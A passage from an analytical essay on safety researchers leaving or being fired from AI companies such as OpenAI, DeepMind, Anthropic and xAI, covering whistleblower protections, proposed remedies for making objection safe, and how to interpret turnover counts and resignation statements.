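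OpenAI has a reasonable case for strict rules. Its designs are very valuable to competitors, and the firings followed the arrest of one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. The company can't protect its secrets if staff decide for themselves which ones are safe to share. Balesni said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, so part of the disagreement may be over whether the rest was still confidential.

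But by late October OpenAI hadn't publicly described the conduct or the information at issue. Korbak and Balesni say the reasons OpenAI gave them concerned contact with outside groups. In its statement to Forlini, OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the firings with METR. Even if all three broke rules, their outspokenness could have made OpenAI keener to look for violations. Nothing published so far proves that or rules it out.

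The researchers' legal position seems weak if the case is about sharing information with outsiders. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, as saying that California law protects disclosures to the government or inside a company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to those outsiders. The researchers would be in a stronger position if they could show that they were dismissed partly because they had objected inside OpenAI to a danger that the law covers.

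Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluation and was finalising contracts with assessors.

Outside testers had already been useful. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks that summer testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reported vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR had not checked this.

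The dispute also resembles an earlier one. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the superalignment team, said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he shared with three outside researchers. He also said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about the company's security. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* relays his account that, before he was fired, interviewers asked him about his views on safety and the superalignment team's loyalty to the company.

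A cautious safety employee at OpenAI who can't tell which conduct led to Korbak losing his job will probably avoid outside researchers altogether, including the ones OpenAI has invited in. Still, two disputes of this kind don't prove that OpenAI punishes dissent.

### Making objection safe

The easiest remedy is a clear written policy on outside contact. A manager can list what staff may share with an evaluator such as METR, which channels they may use and who decides doubtful cases, and promise a decision within two working days. If approval takes a month, people will go back to using their own judgment. A written policy would also have helped OpenAI, because the company could have pointed to the exact rule that someone broke.

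Managers should answer serious objections in writing, with reasons and a date for reviewing the decision, so that an objector who is overruled can see what evidence would reopen it. The record also makes it harder to dismiss her as the team's designated pessimist, because it shows how often she turned out to be right. Written answers take time, so it makes sense to reserve them for concerns about severe harm.

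An objector needs a way to raise her concern with someone other than her manager, ideally a board member or someone outside the company. Aviation offers a good model. American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and a prompt report usually protects them from a penalty. A frontier lab could offer similar protection to a researcher who admits she misconfigured a test environment. The protection would have to exclude deliberate violations, or people could use a report to excuse them.

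If a researcher criticises a manager's project, that manager also shouldn't decide the researcher's bonus that year. Companies can let shares vest monthly, and should promise in writing never to take away or restrict vested equity because of criticism.

Dismissal is the hardest case, because companies sometimes have to fire people who have also raised concerns. If complaining made someone impossible to dismiss, poor performers would have an incentive to complain. A company could have an independent reviewer examine the evidence before it dismisses any safety researcher who has made a serious objection in the past year. The reviewer could then publish one sentence on whether the evidence supports the stated reason, without revealing any secrets. Such a review would have helped in October, when OpenAI asked the public to trust an investigation that nobody outside the company could inspect.

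### How to tell whether it works

A team may receive few complaints because it has few problems or because its members are afraid to complain. In the 1990s the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared hospital units and found that the better-led ones recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. A safety team that introduces a good reporting system should therefore expect more objections at first.

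Comparing the concerns people have with the ones they raise is more informative. Suppose an anonymous survey finds that 10 of a team's 25 members had a serious safety concern in the past year, and that four of those 10 (40%) raised it with someone who could act. If the figure is 70% a year later, objecting has probably become easier. The answers must not reveal who gave them, which is difficult to ensure if only one person on the team works on biological risks.

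A manager can also check whether the objections changed any decisions. If none did, either they were all mistaken or nobody with power was listening. The objectors' pay and promotions are worth tracking too, but with so few people the numbers mean little. If one of the four objectors and three of the other 21 staff leave, the departure rates are 25% and 14%, but if that one objector stayed, the objectors would have the lower rate. Reading the four cases closely would be more useful than calculating a rate.

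People who leave can also help the company check whether its staff feel able to object. Someone outside their old management chain can call them six months later, when they no longer need a reference, and ask what they had wanted to change. The company can then look for each complaint in its records. If most were recorded and answered, staff could object but lost the argument. If most are new to managers, people found it easier to resign than to object.

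## Judging what departures show

A company can phone its former employees and check their complaints against its own records. Outsiders usually have only a resignation post, some news articles and somebody's estimate of how many people have gone. They can still learn something if they take the following steps:

1. Count the people who left over a stated period, and the team they left.
2. Compare that number with ordinary turnover.
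3. Sort the leavers by the reasons they gave, and keep those who gave none as a separate group.
4. Note where they went next.
5. Look for people who shared the leavers' concerns but stayed, or who left without saying anything.

### Counting OpenAI's AGI safety staff

In the best-known count, Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He described the departures, roughly 14 people or 47%, as a slow and steady exodus during 2024. Kokotajlo had resigned in April, so he was partly counting from outside, though he still had friends doing this work at the company.

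Goldman names eight people who left after May: the cofounder John Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned that month. Fortune had already reported the exits of Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner. With Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired along with Aschenbrenner, that makes 14 names, which matches Kokotajlo's estimate. He didn't publish a list, so the match may be a coincidence, but it makes his estimate more believable. If he was counting these same people, two of the 14 hadn't chosen to leave.

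The size of the original group is less certain. Fourteen departures would be only 7% of the columnist's broader estimate of 200 safety staff in 2026. Kokotajlo also seems to have counted how many of a group of 30 remained, which leaves out any new recruits.

Later articles made the estimate sound firmer than it was. Goldman attributed "nearly half" to Kokotajlo. By October, Fortune wrote that it "had become clear" that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had gone, which omitted his name and widened the group. Obsolete's *End of an Era* then cited Fortune for "more than half". Someone who read all three might mistake them for independent counts.

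Obsolete reports that OpenAI grew by nearly 1,000 employees to 1,700 in the year after the board crisis. If its AGI safety staff fell from 30 to 16 over roughly the same period, and it hired no replacements, their share of the workforce fell from about 4% to about 1%.

OpenAI first commented the day after the article appeared, saying it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreeing that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. It gave no count of its own. In OpenAI's favour, Goldman notes that the company had set up a safety and security committee in May and had just appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. Some of the remaining researchers had also moved to teams where they could do similar work.

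Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company. Goldman doesn't say where the other seven on her list went. If most of them joined other safety teams, the field kept their work even though OpenAI lost it. If they went to start-ups with no interest in safety, they may have lost faith in the research as well as in the company.

### Comparing the count with ordinary turnover

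A team of 30 with a yearly turnover of 20% loses about six people a year. Twenty percent is a reasonable round figure for OpenAI. SignalFire's estimate that 67% of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years implies that about 18% left each year.

Another firm's figures lead to a similar result. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports data from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 of them for every one who left, and its research and engineering staff had grown by an average of about 97% a year since 2022. At those rates, a group of 100 would hire about 118 people in a year and lose about 21, ending with 197. This is only a rough check because it combines one year's ratio with average growth over several years.

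Kokotajlo counted 14 departures in about eight months, when ordinary turnover would have produced about four. The difference is large, even allowing for some error in his count.

The length of the period matters as much as the count. Nolan also reports "heavy losses" from the group behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Of the paper's 29 named authors, 13 (45%) have left DeepMind. That is almost the same share as at OpenAI, but the paper came out in 2021. SignalFire's figure for DeepMind, 78% retention after two years, implies that about 12% leave each year. At that rate, about 13 of the 29 would have left after five years anyway.

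A high ratio of hires to leavers can also reflect fast hiring rather than good retention. Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left in 2025, while DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about two by the summer of 2026. If two companies with 1,000 researchers each lost 100 of them in a year, and one hired 2,200 people while the other hired 200, their ratios would also be 22 and two, even though their researchers were equally likely to leave.

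### Why simple probabilities mislead

If each of 30 people has a 20% chance of leaving in a year, and they decide independently, the chance that 14 or more leave is about 1 in 1,100. This doesn't show that only a scandal could explain the departures at OpenAI, because colleagues may influence each other's decisions to leave.

But colleagues don't decide independently. They lose the same manager, hear the same bad news and take calls from the same recruiters or from a friend who has already left. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that people who leave to start companies are "bringing some of their friends with them".

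Suppose instead that in nine years out of ten each person has a 15% chance of leaving, but in the tenth year a respected leader resigns and the chance rises to 65%. Average turnover is still 20%, but 14 or more people will now leave about once every ten years instead of once every 1,100.

The number of departures therefore shows that 2024 was one of OpenAI's bad years, but not why. Of the 14 people named in the press, four left before May, two in May and eight afterwards. This timing fits a team breaking up after losing its leaders, but it also fits rival companies approaching researchers whose jobs had just changed. Kokotajlo said that the exits weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up", but he couldn't speak for all of them, and people who decided separately to leave could still have had the same reason.

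### Reasons people gave from late 2024 onwards

Several later leavers explained themselves in public, so their cases are easier to sort.

| Person | Work | Left | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Adler | Safety lead, OpenAI | November 2024 | Fear of catastrophe and of the race to AGI |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy research, OpenAI | Late 2024 | Better able to pursue the mission elsewhere |
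| Mrinank Sharma | Safeguards research lead, Anthropic | February 2026 | Several world crises, personal values |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research on building and pricing models, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Jimmy Ba | Research and safety lead, xAI | February 2026 | No specific complaint |
| Alex Turner | Safety research, DeepMind | After a May 2026 contract | Military use and surveillance |
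| Bilal Chughtai | AGI safety research, DeepMind | July 2026 | Fear of catastrophe |
| Josh Engels | AGI safety research, DeepMind | By September 2026 | Fear of immense harm |

Adler left OpenAI out of fear, after four years there working partly on tests for dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes him as saying he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondered whether humanity would last until his retirement. He thought that even a company that wanted to be responsible had to hurry if others cut corners. He blamed the race between companies rather than any one decision by OpenAI, so his exit is poor evidence that the company had become worse. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'*, Adler left in mid-November but didn't announce it until late January, so a count of departures made at New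 Year would have missed him.

Campbell's departure is harder to classify. She had worked closely with Miles Brundage and left soon after he resigned and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team. In her farewell message, she said she could no longer see a place at the company for her kind of policy research, which seems to have been her main reason for leaving. She was also unsettled by recent changes and asked colleagues to consider that OpenAI's approach to safety might not be enough for far more powerful systems.

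Sharma and Hitzig resigned on the same Monday in February 2026, for very different reasons. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Sharma had joined Anthropic in 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since early 2025. He had developed defences against bioterrorism, but his letter listed AI as one of several "interconnected crises". He also wrote of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but described no particular decision. He planned to study poetry, and the letter was as much about how he wanted to live as about Anthropic. A team of about ten, like his, would ordinarily lose one or two people a year, though losing the leader is more disruptive.

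Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of “Facebook” path* (2026). She didn't object to all advertising, but users had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on this material could manipulate them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* explains. OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, but Hitzig thought the advertising revenue would give the company strong incentives to break its own rules.

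Hitzig's complaint is serious, but it isn't about extinction, so she doesn't belong in a count of people who left because they feared catastrophe. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous*, Gizmodo preferred her warning to Sharma's because it concerned something real and imminent. Her warning is also easier to test, since regulators can later check what data OpenAI's advertising uses.

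A safety researcher can also leave over something other than AI escaping control. Turner had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years when Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. He had wanted the contract to rule out killer robots and mass surveillance, and had sent DeepMind's chief executive a 25-page proposal. Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, reports his complaint that the proposal went to policy staff and stayed with them until Google had signed. But Turner said he would probably have stayed only a few more months without the deal, so the contract may have affected the timing of his departure more than his decision to leave.

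Chughtai and Engels gave reasons closer to Adler's. Chughtai wrote that AI could "kill us all" and that time to prevent this might be running out, according to Daily Maverick's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports that Engels thought the harm could come within five years. Both warnings appeared within about a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, but Chughtai had left two months earlier, so the September cluster partly reflects when people decided to speak rather than when they left.

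These three departures don't amount to an exodus. If DeepMind's AGI safety team had about 40 people, the middle of the range it gave in 2024, turnover of 12% would mean about five departures a year, or two in the five months after the Pentagon deal. Three public departures is only slightly more than that, though others may have left without announcing it.

Limits on publishing can drive away people with different motives. In 2025 DeepMind introduced a tougher review process and a six-month embargo for some commercially sensitive papers, and Zeki's researchers think this weakened its appeal to scientists. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. A scientist might leave for career reasons, such as wanting credit for a faster model, whereas Brundage and Kokotajlo, who complained about restrictions at OpenAI, were concerned about research on risks. Before grouping such cases, an outsider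 should ask what the company stopped each person from publishing.

Robert O'Callahan left Google in September 2026 because he thought AI was advancing too fast, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Business Insider. He didn't consider catastrophe certain, but thought the risk might make it irresponsible to pursue superintelligence soon. He wasn't on the safety staff; his team designed chips to make AI cheaper and faster. Anyone who counts him among the leavers also has to include Google's chip engineers in the staff being counted, which would make the share who left much smaller.

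### Departures from xAI and Meta

Public farewells at xAI conflict with anonymous complaints. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports that Ba, a cofounder, thanked Musk and promised to stay close as a friend of the team. Norman Mu, who led safety work on xAI's models, left the same week with an equally warm message about what his team had achieved. Musk said that some exits were part of a restructuring to help the company move faster.

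Former employees gave a darker account in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said many colleagues were disillusioned with the company's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever". Both kinds of statement are imperfect evidence, because people who leave on good terms have reasons to be polite, and outsiders can't tell whether an anonymous speaker worked near the safety staff. Turnover rates don't help either, because a single resignation could remove a third or half of xAI's safety staff, which one estimate put at two or three people.

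Dismissals need a separate category because the company chooses the timing. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). This is an allegation, but a court can demand the documents. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. Tech Brew points out that she had recently opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The timing is a reason to investigate but doesn't show which explanation is true, and the same applies to OpenAI's firings of October 2026.

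Meta has no comparably well-known safety resignation. Its safety staff might be content, or they might leave quietly. Meta might also employ fewer people who worry about AI risk. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist in 2024, doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, which probably made the company less attractive to people who feared one.

### How far to trust people who leave

Former employees' inside knowledge supports some of their claims better than others. Turner is a good witness to what managers told him about the Pentagon contract, but he has less basis for saying why they signed it. People inside and outside the companies already say, as Adler does, that no company has solved alignment, so his resignation adds little evidence for it.

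Giving up money suggests someone is sincere. Turner said he had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed, while people who move between top AI companies usually collect a large bonus. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth. But a sincere person can still be mistaken or have seen only part of what happened.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner tells readers that they can't verify his characterisations and should "weight them accordingly". He had asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose the contract. When Dean left that August, Turner was pleased but added that no public information linked the move to the Pentagon. Dean said that he and his colleagues wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up.

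A leaver's next employer can also affect what the departure shows. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, which benefits if people think OpenAI is careless. But someone who wants to continue safety research and thinks OpenAI neglects it would naturally go to Anthropic as well. Zeki found that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic, so a safety researcher who goes there may just be making the same move as many others in the field.

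Some former employees are campaigning. Days before Kokotajlo's count appeared, he and Saunders wrote to the sponsor of a California AI bill that OpenAI's objections to it "do not seem in good faith". He wasn't a neutral observer, though that doesn't make his count wrong.

Campbell's statements about OpenAI show how the setting can change an account. Her farewell message in 2024 was fairly gentle and thanked the company for supporting unusual research. In May 2026 she testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products and that she believed it was abandoning its commitment to safety. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Witnesses have a strong reason to tell the truth under oath, but lawyers choose witnesses who help their case, and Musk owns a competitor.

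Joshua Achiam, then still OpenAI's chief futurist, also testified. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, lists him among several witnesses who disputed Musk's claims that the company had given up on safety. Both men had an interest, Achiam as an employee and Musk as a rival, so the facts they agree on are more useful than either side's interpretation. Nobody denies that OpenAI closed both of the long-term safety teams Campbell described.

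The size of a leaver's audience is almost no guide to credibility. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views, Leike's 6.1 million and Sharma's about one million. Yet Leike had led the team he was writing about, while Coxon hadn't worked on safety. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing helped, because the public had already turned against data centres. He also discusses "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true.

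### People who stay or leave quietly

Counting exits can miss most of the people who object. About 600 Google employees reportedly opposed the Pentagon deal, and even if ten had resigned over it, a count of exits would have missed 98% of them. The signatories of the July 2026 letter on slowing AI included cofounders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, none of whom had quit to sign. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" while still working there.

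People who stay aren't neutral either. Kokotajlo warned of groupthink among those left at OpenAI, where the majority's opinion and people's own incentives both affect what seems reasonable. On his account, it is unsurprising that AI company staff tend to conclude their own company should win.

When people leave without giving a reason, any estimate of how many left over safety has a wide margin of error. Suppose 14 people leave, four of them blame the company's attitude to safety, and ten say nothing. The share who left for that reason could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. News coverage tends to suggest the higher figure because people who leave for ordinary reasons, such as a shorter commute, rarely write about it publicly.

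Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former staff from criticizing the company, which makes it hard to compare public criticism before and after that month. An increase afterward could mean that the company had become worse, or just that former staff felt free to talk.

### What departures do to the people who remain

Departures can also change the balance of opinion on a team. On a team of 25, for example, 15 people might be very worried about catastrophe and ten less worried. If six of the very worried (40%) and one of the others (10%) leave, nine of each remain, and the very worried fall from 60% of the team to 50%.

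These numbers are illustrative. Replacing the seven leavers might not restore the balance. Six of the seven recruits would have to be very worried for the team to have 15 very worried people again. If 60% of recruits are very worried, as on the original team, the very worried share recovers to about 53%. If the same rates held every year, that share would fall to about 37% after five years and eventually settle at 27%, even though the company never changed its hiring standard.

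Executives would probably hear fewer complaints, but they might not otherwise notice the change. The team might even do better work if Ruth stays and Owen is among those who leave.

The balance could also move the other way if less worried researchers care more about pay. They might be the first to accept a rival's offer, leaving a smaller and more worried team. Nobody has published the data needed to tell which happens. A company would have to ask its safety staff about their risk beliefs when they join and every year afterwards, using a question with a fixed outcome and date. An outside researcher could then match the answers to later departures without showing managers who said what. The yearly answers would also show whether a team had become less worried because its worried members left or because they changed their minds.

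One team would be too small for such a study. In the example, 40% of the very worried group leaves, compared with 10% of the other group. But even if belief had no effect on who left, at least six of the seven leavers would come from the very worried group about 12% of the time by chance. Researchers would need to combine data from several teams over several years. They would also have to compare people with similar seniority and unvested shares, and separate those whose team had just closed from those whose jobs hadn't changed.
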